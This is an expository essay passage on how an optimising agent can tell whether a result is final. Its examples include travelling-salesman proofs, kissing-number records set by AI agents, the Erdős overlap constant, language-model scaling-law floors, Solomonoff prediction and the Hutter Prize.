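An agent that has to prove or refute the continuum hypothesis from ZFC therefore need not begin, because the independence proof shows that no amount of computation will succeed unless ZFC is inconsistent. An inconsistent ZFC would prove every statement, including this one, so an agent with computation to spare might still look for a contradiction. The machine that looks for a proof of 0 = 1 carries out the same search.

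An agent told to find out whether the continuum hypothesis is *true* has a different objective. Some set theorists hope to find new axioms that settle it, while others doubt that it has a single correct answer. More computation could show what follows from each proposed axiom, but someone would still have to judge which axioms to accept.

### Searching through every program at once

An agent with no limit on its search still has to decide what to try first. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. His universal search runs every possible program side by side and checks their outputs. A program of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^−ℓ of the running time. If such a program finds a solution in *t* steps, universal search finds one in about 2^ℓ · *t* steps, plus checking time.

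The multiplier depends on the program's length, not on the difficulty of the particular problem, so no other program can beat universal search by more than a constant factor. In practice the constant is usually far too large, at about a million for a 20-bit program and 10^30 for a 100-bit one. If P = NP, universal search already runs in polynomial time on every such problem that has a solution, although the constant might make it useless.

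Universal search runs forever if there is no solution. A long search without success rules out only programs that are both short and fast. After 10^30 total steps, each 50-bit program has received about 10^15 steps, but each 100-bit program has received less than one. The search may therefore have barely begun to run a program that would succeed.

Universal search is never far from the fastest method, but some problems have no fastest method. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his speed-up theorem. For any computable amount of improvement, such as cutting a running time from *t* steps to the logarithm of *t*, he showed how to construct a function for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. If one program takes a tower of *n* twos steps on input *n*, another takes at most a tower of *n* − 1, another a tower of *n*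 − 2, and so on forever, though each improvement may start only at larger inputs. This does not conflict with Levin's result, because the values of Blum's functions are not easy to check.

An agent can compute the value of such a function for one particular input and stop, but it can never finish looking for the function's fastest program, however much computation it has, because no fastest program exists. An agent looking for the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in a better position, since a shortest proof does exist. An automatic optimiser wouldn't solve the problem, because Blum proved in 1971 that no mechanical procedure can turn every program for a function into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs.

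Blum built his functions specifically to prove the theorem. The routing and packing problems that companies use computers to solve normally have a best answer, and the difficulty is proving that someone has found it.

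## Shortest tours and record constructions: scores with and without a proved best

In the travelling salesman problem, an agent looks for the shortest tour that visits every place on a list once and returns to the start. A shortest tour always exists, because the places can be visited in finitely many orders. But an agent that finds it can't tell from the tour alone that it is the shortest, and needs a separate proof that no other tour is shorter. Researchers have found such proofs for tours of more than 80,000 places. For some other problems, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one, they keep improving the best known answer without knowing how much improvement is left.

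### Closing in from both sides

Any tour gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. A lower bound is a length that no tour can beat. If a tour's length equals a lower bound, that tour is the shortest and the search can stop.

Suppose two islands have three towns each. Travelling between two towns on the same island takes two hours. Three one-hour bridges pair each town with a different town on the other island. Any other journey between the islands takes three hours. A tour can visit the three towns on one island, cross a bridge, visit the other three and return over a second bridge, which takes 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 10 hours. Any tour has six legs, and at most three can be bridges. The remaining legs take at least two hours each, so no tour takes less than nine hours.

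For larger problems, researchers get lower bounds from linear programming, a fast method of minimising a total subject to simple rules. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains how this works for tours. Each link between two places gets a value from 0 to 1, and a real tour has 1 for every link it uses and 0 for the rest. The values at each place must add up to two, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. The values on the links leading out of any group of places must add up to at least two, which rules out separate loops. Every tour obeys these rules, so the lowest total they allow cannot be longer than the shortest tour. But the rules also allow fractions. On the islands, giving each bridge a value of 1 and each of the six local links a value of one half produces a total of nine hours, although nobody could travel that way.

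Researchers can raise the bound by adding rules that every tour obeys but the fractional answer breaks, known as cutting planes. They can also branch, which means splitting the tours into groups and finding a bound for each group. Branching is enough for the islands. A tour that leaves an island has to come back, so it crosses the water two, four or six times:

- With two crossings, the four local legs take eight hours and the crossings at least two, which makes at least 10.
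- With four crossings, at most three use bridges, so the crossings take at least 3 + 3 = 6 hours. The two local legs take four more, which again makes at least 10.
- With six crossings, the tour takes at least 3 + 9 = 12 hours.

No tour takes less than ten hours, so the ten-hour tour is the shortest. An agent could also have shown this by comparing all 60 possible tours, but with 20 towns there would be about 6 × 10^16 tours to compare.

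Branch and cut, the standard method for large problems, combines branching with cutting planes. In principle it always finishes, because repeated splitting eventually leaves groups of one tour each. If all distances are whole numbers, it can stop before the bounds meet. A lower bound of 9.1 hours would have settled the island problem, because every tour would then have to take at least ten.

### The cost of the proof

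In December 2024 William Cook at Waterloo and Keld Helsgaun at Roskilde University began looking for the quickest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Within an hour of receiving the table of walking times, Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, which saved nearly four hours, or 0.09 per cent. According to the University of Waterloo, no reordering of the stops can shorten this tour by even one second.

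Proving that no shorter tour exists took about another two months. The whole computation used roughly 44 CPU-years, where a CPU-year is one processor core running for a year. Branching accounted for about ten of these, and much of the rest went into strengthening the linear program beforehand. An agent that only needed a good tour could have stopped on the first day. The best tour was found on the second day, and almost all the computation went into ruling out a better one.

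The team was confident before it had the proof. By 14 December, three independent runs of Helsgaun's program had found tours of the same length, and one of his earlier tours, through 40,426 places in Japan, had proved optimal. Finding the tour early also made the proof easier, because the proof program could discard any branch whose lower bound was at least the tour's length.

| Problem | Places | Solved | Branches examined | CPU-years |
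|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 49,603 | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 |
| UK pubs | 49,687 | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 |
| Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 |
| Japanese stores | 40,426 | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 |
| Korean bars | 81,998 | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 |

The Korean problem had far more places than the British one but took less than a fifth of the computation. The researchers spent longer on cutting planes and compared 16 ways of splitting before each branch to reduce the number of branches. They could not run enough trials to tell how much of the improvement was luck.

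The last fraction of a per cent can take years to remove, as it did in an older 85,900-point problem from chip design at Bell Laboratories. The shortest tour has length 142,382,641, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Judging by the university's list of records, the best tour known in 1991 was already within 0.09 per cent of that length, and ten years and eight records later the best was still 0.008 per cent too long. The proof of optimality then ran from February 2005 to April 2006 and took about 136 CPU-years, according to the university's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*.

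Few people could repeat a computation of that size, so researchers prepared a certificate containing the tour, the tree of branches, and a linear program for each final branch. Anyone can confirm the tour's length by adding up 85,900 distances, but confirming that no tour is shorter requires checking the whole tree.

For some problems, a small gap remains between the best known tour and the proved lower bound. The University of Waterloo also keeps the records for a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world. A lower bound from June 2007 shows that the best known tour is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest. Size is not the only obstacle, since the university's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a gap of 0.024 per cent for 71,009 cities in China, a smaller problem than the Korean one.

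### Checkers

Upper and lower bounds can also meet in a game. Suppose a win for Black scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A strategy that guarantees Black at least a draw shows that the game is worth at least 0 to Black, and a strategy that guarantees White at least a draw shows that it is worth at most 0. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced that it had both strategies for checkers, which means the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

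Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the team did not have to examine them all. It worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and forwards from the start until the lines of play reached those positions. To show that White can hold a draw, the program needs only one good reply to each of Black's moves. The project began in 1989 and took 18 years.

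A program with both strategies can't improve its result against a perfect opponent by thinking longer. But a program whose goal is to win as many games as possible against people could keep studying the mistakes they tend to make, because some drawn positions are harder for people than others. Chess is also a finite game with a definite value, but it has so many more positions that nobody expects to solve it in the same way.

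### Spheres in eleven dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, it is six. Six coins fit around a central coin of the same size. Seven can't, because the centres of neighbouring outer coins are at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre of the middle one, so seven would need at least 420 degrees, more than the 360 available. In three dimensions the kissing number is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether a thirteenth sphere might fit, and more than two centuries passed before anyone proved that it can't.

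Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, list the only dimensions whose kissing numbers are known: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 8, a very symmetrical arrangement has 240 spheres. Linear programming can limit how many pairs of spheres lie at each angle, and here it gives an upper bound of 240, so an agent working on this dimension can stop.

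In dimension 11 the bounds on the kissing number are far apart. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University in Finland, raised it to 592 in 2022. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well, found an arrangement of 593 spheres. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds* reports that Ganzhinov thought the lower bound was still weak and expected it to go well beyond 600.

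It passed 600 in April 2026 on EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, see one another's best attempts and discuss them. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 8 April, when one agent submitted an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped very slightly. Other agents reduced the overlap so far that the site's operators had to make the checking program more precise. One agent then noticed that most of the numbers describing the angles were close to whole numbers and rounded them off, which removed the overlap.

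The same method soon gave 600 spheres. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared a core of 496. This suggested that a more general kind of exact arrangement might hold more, and by 11 April the agents had reached 604. An ordinary computer can quickly check the result by comparing all 182,106 pairs of spheres.

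The proved upper bound is 868, according to a table in Cohn and Li (2024). The kissing number in dimension 11 is therefore at least 604 and at most 868, and an agent with 604 spheres can't tell whether its arrangement is the best possible or as many as 264 spheres short.

Even an arrangement that looks full may have room for another sphere. In September 2026 Yang and colleagues raised the record in dimension 25 from 197,579 spheres to 197,580. Their AI system made room for the extra sphere by moving a layer of 552 spheres together, without changing the angles within the layer. They also set records in 18 other dimensions. In dimension 12, *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) reports a valid arrangement of 841 spheres, one more than before, and one of 842 that narrowly fails because its closest pair is 59.94 degrees apart instead of the required 60. Someone may be able to repair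 it, or 842 spheres may not fit at all.

### A constant between two bounds

Scores do not have to be whole numbers. In 1955 Paul Erdős asked about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size. The overlap is the number of times the most common difference occurs when each number in the second set is subtracted from each number in the first. The goal is to make the overlap as small as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} have an overlap of 2, because 1 − 3 and 2 − 4 are both −2. The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} have an overlap of 1. When *n* is large, the smallest possible overlap is about *c* times *n*, where the exact value of the constant *c* is unknown.

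A construction for this problem is a step function, whose graph is made of flat pieces. The height of each piece is the share of the numbers in one stretch that go into the first set. A computer can calculate the largest overlap for any such function, and *c* can't be higher than that, so a single function is enough to prove an upper bound.

AlphaEvolve's best function had 95 pieces and lowered the bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* introduced TTT-Discover, which keeps training its language model while working on a problem. Its 600-piece function lowered the bound to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. A much simpler method, drawing 25,600 answers from a language model and keeping the best, also beat AlphaEvolve.

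Together AI's own agents then reached 0.380871. More than ten other agents on EinsteinArena submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 discussion threads, but by mid-April none had done better. Bianchi and colleagues mention a later score of 0.380868 by a system called SimpleTES. In September, *EvoDuet* (2026) reported 0.380859 from a system that searches the web for ideas while it solves a problem. The system built on a construction that others had made public, so its own computation is only part of what the result required.

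A lower bound on *c* is harder to prove because it has to hold for every possible function. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, use the same idea as the linear programs for tours. They replace the functions with a larger set of objects that is easier to search and includes a counterpart of every function. The lowest score in this set can't be higher than *c*, so it is a lower bound. Adding a rule that all the original functions obey shrinks the set and can raise the bound.

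One AI agent proposed such rules, and another checked the arguments for them and looked for counterexamples. These checks matter because a rule that excludes even one real function can produce a false bound. For the overlap problem, the agents noticed that earlier work had not fully used the fact that each share lies between 0 and 1. Adding this constraint raised the lower bound from 0.379005 to 0.37912. People reviewed the argument, and a calculation that tracks every rounding error certified the number.

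The next table combines these results with the history of published bounds on the page *Erdős minimum overlap constant*. The gap is the percentage by which the upper bound exceeds the lower one.

| Date | *c* is at least | *c* is at most | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1959 | 0.356393 | 0.4 | 12.2% |
| 1996 | 0.356393 | 0.382002 | 7.2% |
| 2016 | 0.356393 | 0.380927 | 6.9% |
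| 2022 | 0.379005 | 0.380927 | 0.507% |
| 2025 | 0.379005 | 0.380924 | 0.506% |
| January 2026 | 0.379005 | 0.380876 | 0.494% |
| June 2026 | 0.37912 | 0.380868 | 0.461% |
| September 2026 | 0.37912 | 0.380859 | 0.459% |

Most of the progress since 1996 came from one lower bound, which Ethan White proved in 2022. The AI constructions from 2025 and 2026 lowered the upper bound by a total of 0.000068, while Kim and Pilanci raised the lower bound by 0.000115.

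### What more computation bought

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, improved on the record for several problems, and fell short on some others. In the mode they used for most record attempts, each program the language model writes is itself a search method. The program might get, say, 100 seconds to improve on the best construction so far, enough time to test millions of candidates. One call to the language model can therefore start a very large amount of ordinary computation, which takes much less computing per candidate than calling the model each time.

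On a problem closely related to minimum overlap, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but they made more calls to the language model in total. The extra hardware therefore reduced the time needed to beat the record but increased the cost.

Paying for a better model did not always help either. The cheaper of two models needed about twice as many calls on this problem but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, so running it many times was the least expensive way to beat the record, at a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that mixed the two models did better than runs with only the expensive one, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions were more varied.

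A score can be far from its ceiling even after a run of small gains, so an agent that stops because gains are small may stop much too early. Another of these problems, the second autocorrelation inequality, asks for a function with the highest possible score, and no function can score above 1. Before AlphaEvolve the record was 0.88922, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). AlphaEvolve's first attempt raised it by 0.007, to 0.8962. Its second, reported six months later, reached 0.9610, a gain more than nine times as large. By May 2026 agents on EinsteinArena had reached 0.9626.

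### How an agent can tell that a record is final

Tour length and the kissing number in dimension 11 both have a best possible value, and an agent could reach either one without knowing it had. Branch and cut can often prove that a tour is the shortest, using tens or hundreds of CPU-years. Kissing numbers can also be settled in principle, because the logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure that can decide any question of this kind about finitely many real coordinates. But checking whether 605 spheres fit around a central one in 11 dimensions involves 6,655 coordinates, and known versions of the procedure would need far more computation than any physical computer could perform.

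More hardware alone may not raise the bounds that people can compute. Kim and Pilanci point out that describing functions in finer detail does not by itself tighten their relaxation, because that requires finding a valid rule that earlier versions left out. Mathematicians may find such a rule tomorrow or not for decades. Finding the shortest compressed version of a text is harder still, because no program can do it for every text.

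An agent without a proof can use its track record to judge whether an answer is optimal. Helsgaun's repeated arrival at the same tour length was good evidence because proofs had confirmed earlier tours found in the same way. If 20 such tours had all turned out to be optimal, an agent could reasonably be about 95 per cent confident in the next one. In the unsolved dimensions of the kissing problem, nobody has ever confirmed a record as final, so an agent has no such track record to use. When AlphaEvolve finds the best known answer again, that answer may be optimal or may only be the one such searches tend to find.

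### Within one per cent of the best

An agent can finish much sooner if it is asked for a tour at most 1 per cent longer than the shortest, instead of the shortest itself. It then has to find a tour whose length is close enough to a lower bound, and it doesn't need to know the exact optimum.

If the direct route between two places is never longer than a detour, meeting a very loose tolerance takes almost no computation. The agent first uses a simple, fast method to find the shortest network of links that connects all the places. Removing one link from any tour leaves a connected network, so the shortest network can't be longer than the shortest tour. Walking along every link twice visits every place, and skipping places already visited doesn't make the walk longer, so the resulting tour is at most twice as long as the shortest. On the islands, the network consists of the three bridges and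 two local links and takes seven hours, so this method guarantees a tour of at most 14 hours.

A tighter tolerance can require far more computation, as it did in the search for the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. The University of Waterloo's *SW24978* records that by 26 August 2001, less than a week of running time on one 500 MHz computer had produced a tour and a lower bound within 0.041 per cent of each other. An agent with a tolerance of 0.05 per cent could have stopped there. Closing the gap completely took 84.8 CPU-years on faster processors, and the final tour was only 0.01 per cent shorter than the August 2001 tour.

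An agent may meet its tolerance long before it can prove that it has. The minimum overlap construction from 1996 scores 0.382002, less than 0.8 per cent above White's lower bound, so it was already within 1 per cent of the best. But the lower bound known at the time left room for an error of 7 per cent. An agent with a tolerance of 1 per cent would have had no proof that it could stop until 2022, although it needed no better construction. With a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, it would still be working now. Proving that the best construction of September 2026 meets that tolerance would require raising the lower bound to about 0.3805, an increase nearly 12 times as large as Kim and Pilanci's.

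In dimension 11, the upper bound is 868 spheres, so an agent that has found 604 can prove only that it has at least 69.6 per cent of the maximum. To prove that it is within 1 per cent, it would have to find 860 spheres, or someone would have to lower the upper bound to 610.

A tolerance can also apply to the size of the latest improvement. EinsteinArena gives first place to a new submission only if it beats the leader by a set margin, which differs from problem to problem. An agent could likewise stop when a year of work gains less than some minimum. This rule works for any score because it doesn't need a bound on the best possible one, but it doesn't show how far the agent is from the best. An agent using it on the kissing number in dimension 11 would have stopped at 582 spheres.

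## Predicting text: a score with a ceiling that nobody can identify

Records for sphere arrangements improve in jumps, so nobody can tell from a year without a new record how much improvement is left. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, improve much more smoothly. As developers use more computation for training, the model's average error in predicting the next word falls along a regular curve. Researchers can estimate a ceiling without a proof by fitting a formula to this curve and calculating where it should level off, but fits to much the same training runs give different estimates.

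### Scoring a prediction

A language model reads a text up to some point and gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose the text is "prices rose sharply", and the model gives "prices" a probability of 1/16 as the first word, "rose" 1/4 after "prices", and "sharply" 1/8 after "prices rose". The model's probability for the whole text is the product of these, 1/512.

The *log-likelihood* is the logarithm of that probability, which is −9 in base 2. Dropping the minus sign gives a total loss of 9 bits, and dividing that by the number of words gives the *cross-entropy loss*, here 3 bits per word. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes this loss as the average surprisal, where a word's surprisal is the loss it contributes. The three words contribute 4, 2 and 3 bits. If the model had given "rose" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, the total loss would have been one bit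 lower.

The loss also measures the size of the file that the model can compress the text into. Arithmetic coding gives every possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, as wide as the text's probability. Specifying a point inside an interval of width 1/512 takes about 9 bits, and anyone with the same model can recover the text from that point. Predicting the next word and compressing the text therefore have the same objective, as Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip*.

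Arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the ideal length even for a long text, so nearly all further gains must come from better probabilities. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) makes the same distinction, describing coding as bounded and modelling as not computable.

### Why the loss cannot fall to zero

Suppose a writer who has just written "tomorrow it will" continues with "rain" three times in four and "snow" once in four. A model that assigns these same probabilities loses 0.415 bits when the word is "rain" and 2 bits when it is "snow", or 0.811 bits on average. This average is the *entropy* of the writer's choice. A model that gives each word a probability of one half loses 1 bit on average, and one that overestimates the chance of "rain" at 90 per cent loses 0.944.

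If *p* is the true probability of a word and *q* is the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

```
expected loss = Σ p · log₂(1/q)
              = Σ p · log₂(1/p)  +  Σ p · log₂(p/q)
                   (entropy)            (penalty)
```

The penalty is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Computation can reduce the penalty but not the entropy. A model may do better than the entropy on one short text by luck, but no model can do so on average.

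We can calculate the entropy of the example writer's text in two lines because we know the true probabilities. Nobody knows them for English, so researchers have to estimate its entropy from the losses of imperfect models.

### Fitting a curve to the loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss fell as a power of the computation used, with no sign of levelling off. The paper noted that the loss would have to level off eventually because language has non-zero entropy. It also found that two of its formulas would contradict each other at much larger scales, because one predicted a lower loss than the other allowed with the available text. It conjectured that the point where they crossed gave a rough estimate of the entropy.

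In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, often called the Chinchilla law after one of their models, that includes the floor explicitly:

```
L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. *E*, the irreducible loss, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Researchers usually interpret it as the entropy of the text.

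Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. If the developer divides it well between model size and text, the excess over *E* falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) gives Hoffmann's exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so that power is about −0.15. Halving the excess then takes about 90 times as much computation.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from Hoffmann's plots and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had biased the published constants. Confidence intervals as narrow as Hoffmann's would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit, to 217 of the smaller runs.

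| Fit | *E* | Power of computation | Computation needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | −0.154 | 91 times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | −0.178 | 49 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, 2026 | 1.91 | −0.199 | 33 times |

These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. A model with a loss of 2.0 would be 0.31 above the first fit's floor but only 0.09 above the third's.

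In the table, the higher the floor, the faster the curve approaches it. Far above the floor, a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly towards a high one. Researchers can tell the two apart only from runs close to the floor, which take the most computation. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) relates the difficulty to the Rashomon effect, in which very different formulas fit the same data about equally well. Finding the best fit also requires a search, and the standard procedure starts from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

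Estimating *E* also means extrapolating to infinite computation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula predicts the losses of larger models from those of smaller ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew.

There is also some reason to doubt that *E* measures the entropy of text. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) reports that recent studies found most proposed improvements to models and training shifted *E* but left the exponents unchanged. A better model can't change the entropy of a text, so if it changes *E*, at least part of *E* comes from the method, and the true floor is lower than *E*.

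### When the text runs out

The 2026 fit shows how much the score depends on the supply of text. In the table below, "unlimited" means the second term of the formula has shrunk to zero.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.52 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 10 | 2.33 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 10 | 2.35 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.16 |
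| Unlimited | 20 billion | Unlimited | 2.17 |

An infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens does slightly worse than a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. If the amount of text is fixed, the loss therefore levels off well above *E* as the model grows.

That calculation assumes that the model reads each token once. A developer can train on the same text repeatedly, but after too many passes the model starts to memorise the text, and its predictions of new text get worse. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for repetition to the scaling law in 2026. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) used the new law to work out how to allocate computation and found that, for small and moderate amounts of text, the predicted loss reaches a minimum and then rises as computation increases. It rises because extra computation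 has to go into a larger model or more passes, and both increase the penalty.

An agent doesn't have to use all its computation, so it could stop at the minimum loss, and its return curve would be flat from there on. The paper attributes the rise in loss to the training method, which does too little to discourage memorisation. It reports that *ensembling*, which means training several models and averaging their probabilities, can restore steady gains. An ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its models. For example, if one model assigns the correct word a probability of 1/2 and another assigns it 1/8, their losses are 1 and 3 bits, an average of 2. The averaged probability is 5/16, which gives a loss of about 1.68 bits.

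*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) considers training on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation, and proposes comparing methods by their asymptotes, the losses they would approach as computation grows. Ensembling and better protection against memorisation both lower the loss, and training a new model on text generated by an earlier one can lower it too. An agent whose loss has stopped falling may therefore have reached the limit of its method rather than of the text, and it can't tell which from the loss curve.

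### A predictor that uses every program

Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that cannot be improved on in this way. It relies on a simple property of averages. Suppose an agent has eight models of a source of text. One is exactly right, but the agent doesn't know which. It gives each model a weight of 1/8 and averages the probabilities they assign to the whole text. That average is at least one-eighth of the right model's probability, so the agent's total loss is at most 3 bits more than the right model's, however long the text is.

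Solomonoff's predictor, usually written *M*, does the same with every program that computes probabilities. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so short programs count for more. Let μ be the true source and *K*(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. For any text *x*,

```
M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)
so   −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)
```

The predictor's total loss is at most *K*(μ) bits more than that of someone who knew the source from the beginning, even if the text never ends. Here *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the source, which depends slightly on the programming language. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses natural logarithms and so gives the bound on the expected excess as *K*(μ) ln 2. If a program of a million bits describes the source, the average excess over the first billion words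 is at most a thousandth of a bit per word. Solomonoff worked with sequences of 0s and 1s, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends such results to any finite alphabet.

When the source involves no chance, its entropy is zero and the bound applies to the entire loss. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of an endless string of 1s. A very short program prints it, so the predictor soon becomes almost certain that the next symbol will be 1.

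No computer can run this predictor exactly, because some programs run forever without producing their next symbol and no method can identify all of them (the halting problem). An agent can approximate the predictor by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close its approximation is.

The agent also can't work out when it has collected all of the finite gain. Suppose a source prints 0 at each step while some Turing machine runs, and switches to 1s forever if the machine halts. A program for the source is only a little longer than a description of the machine. After a billion 0s, the predictor gives a 1 only a small probability, so it loses many bits if the machine halts at that moment. No computable formula gives a deadline for the last serious error based on the length of the source's program, because it would also give a computable upper bound on the busy beaver function,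 which has none.

If a source does involve chance, the agent can add up its total loss, but it doesn't know how much of that loss was unavoidable.

### The shortest description of a text

Solomonoff's theorem is about a source that could produce many texts. A single text also has a limit, its *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of the letter *a* have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. Most possible texts have no such short program. Each added byte multiplies the number of possible files by 256, so fewer than 0.4 per cent of files of a given length can shrink by a byte or more.

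An agent can look for shorter descriptions by running programs side by side, as in universal search, and each one it finds lowers the upper limit on the complexity. For tours, researchers could also raise a lower limit until it met the upper one. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that the lower limit on complexity can be raised only a little.

Suppose a program lists every proof from some set of axioms until it finds one showing that a particular text has a complexity above a million bits, meaning that no program of a million bits or fewer prints it. The program then prints that text and stops. The program might be 10,000 bits long, including the axioms. If it ever found such a proof, it would be a 10,000-bit program that prints the text, so the proved statement would be false. If the axioms prove only true statements, the search therefore never succeeds. The same argument works for any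 threshold much above 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes.

Almost every gigabyte of coin flips has a complexity close to a gigabyte, but these axioms can't prove that any particular one has a complexity of even two kilobytes. An agent that has found the shortest program for a long text can never prove that it is the shortest. Stronger axioms raise the threshold only by about as much as they lengthen the program that searches for proofs.

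### The Hutter Prize

Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered money for compressing Wikipedia. The current task uses enwik9, which is the first billion bytes of a copy from March 2006. An entry has to reproduce every byte, and its score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the programs. If program size didn't count, an entrant could hide the whole file in the decompressor and submit an empty archive. A large language model trained elsewhere would do badly under this rule, because its parameters count as part of the program and may be larger than the file.

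An entrant who beats the record by some percentage receives that percentage of €500,000, and the improvement must be at least 1 per cent. Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the record as 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024. That is 5 per cent below the 2019 starting point. Bowery (2026) wrote in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* in August that entries were arriving 30 times as fast as before.

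The Hutter Prize rules allow about 50 hours on one core of an ordinary processor, 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chips. The organisers' FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, explains that more computation and memory do improve compression, but that the prize is meant to reward ideas rather than whoever can afford the most hardware. It considers penalising slow programs instead. In theory, the natural penalty is one bit for each doubling of the running time, so a program that took 30 days would lose only 21 bits to one that took a second, which is less than three bytes out of 110 million.

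Under a fixed time limit, faster code allows better prediction. *cmix-obias*, a recent submission, increased its speed by 76 per cent and used the time saved to run a larger neural network.

Matt Mahoney's public benchmark uses the same file but has no such hardware limits. Most of these entries come from his *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, updated in March 2026. The last row shows He's later program.

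| Program | Time to compress | File plus decompressor |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 1.7 minutes | 322.6 MB |
| lpaq9m | 14 minutes | 144.1 MB |
| paq8hp12 | 10.5 hours | 132.4 MB |
| phda9 | 24 hours | 116.6 MB |
| cmix | 7.2 days | 108.2 MB |
| tufazip | about a week on two graphics chips | 105.4 MB |

The times come from different machines, but the pattern of shrinking gains is clear enough. lpaq9m takes about nine times as long as gzip and saves 179 megabytes, while cmix takes seven times as long as phda9 and saves eight. Memory also matters. durilca'kingsize reached 127.8 megabytes in 23 minutes using 13 gigabytes of memory, beating paq8hp12, which took more than 10 hours with less than two gigabytes.

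Tufazip predicts with a neural network of 163 million parameters that keeps learning as it compresses. The decompressor repeats the same learning from the same starting point, so the file doesn't have to contain the finished network. The starting point takes up only 4.33 megabytes. Tufazip's result is 4.5 per cent smaller than Orav and Knoll's under the benchmark's rules, which don't count the size of the compressor. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that Tufazip came second on the benchmark in September, but that by 21 November a dozen programs combining neural networks with other methods could beat it.

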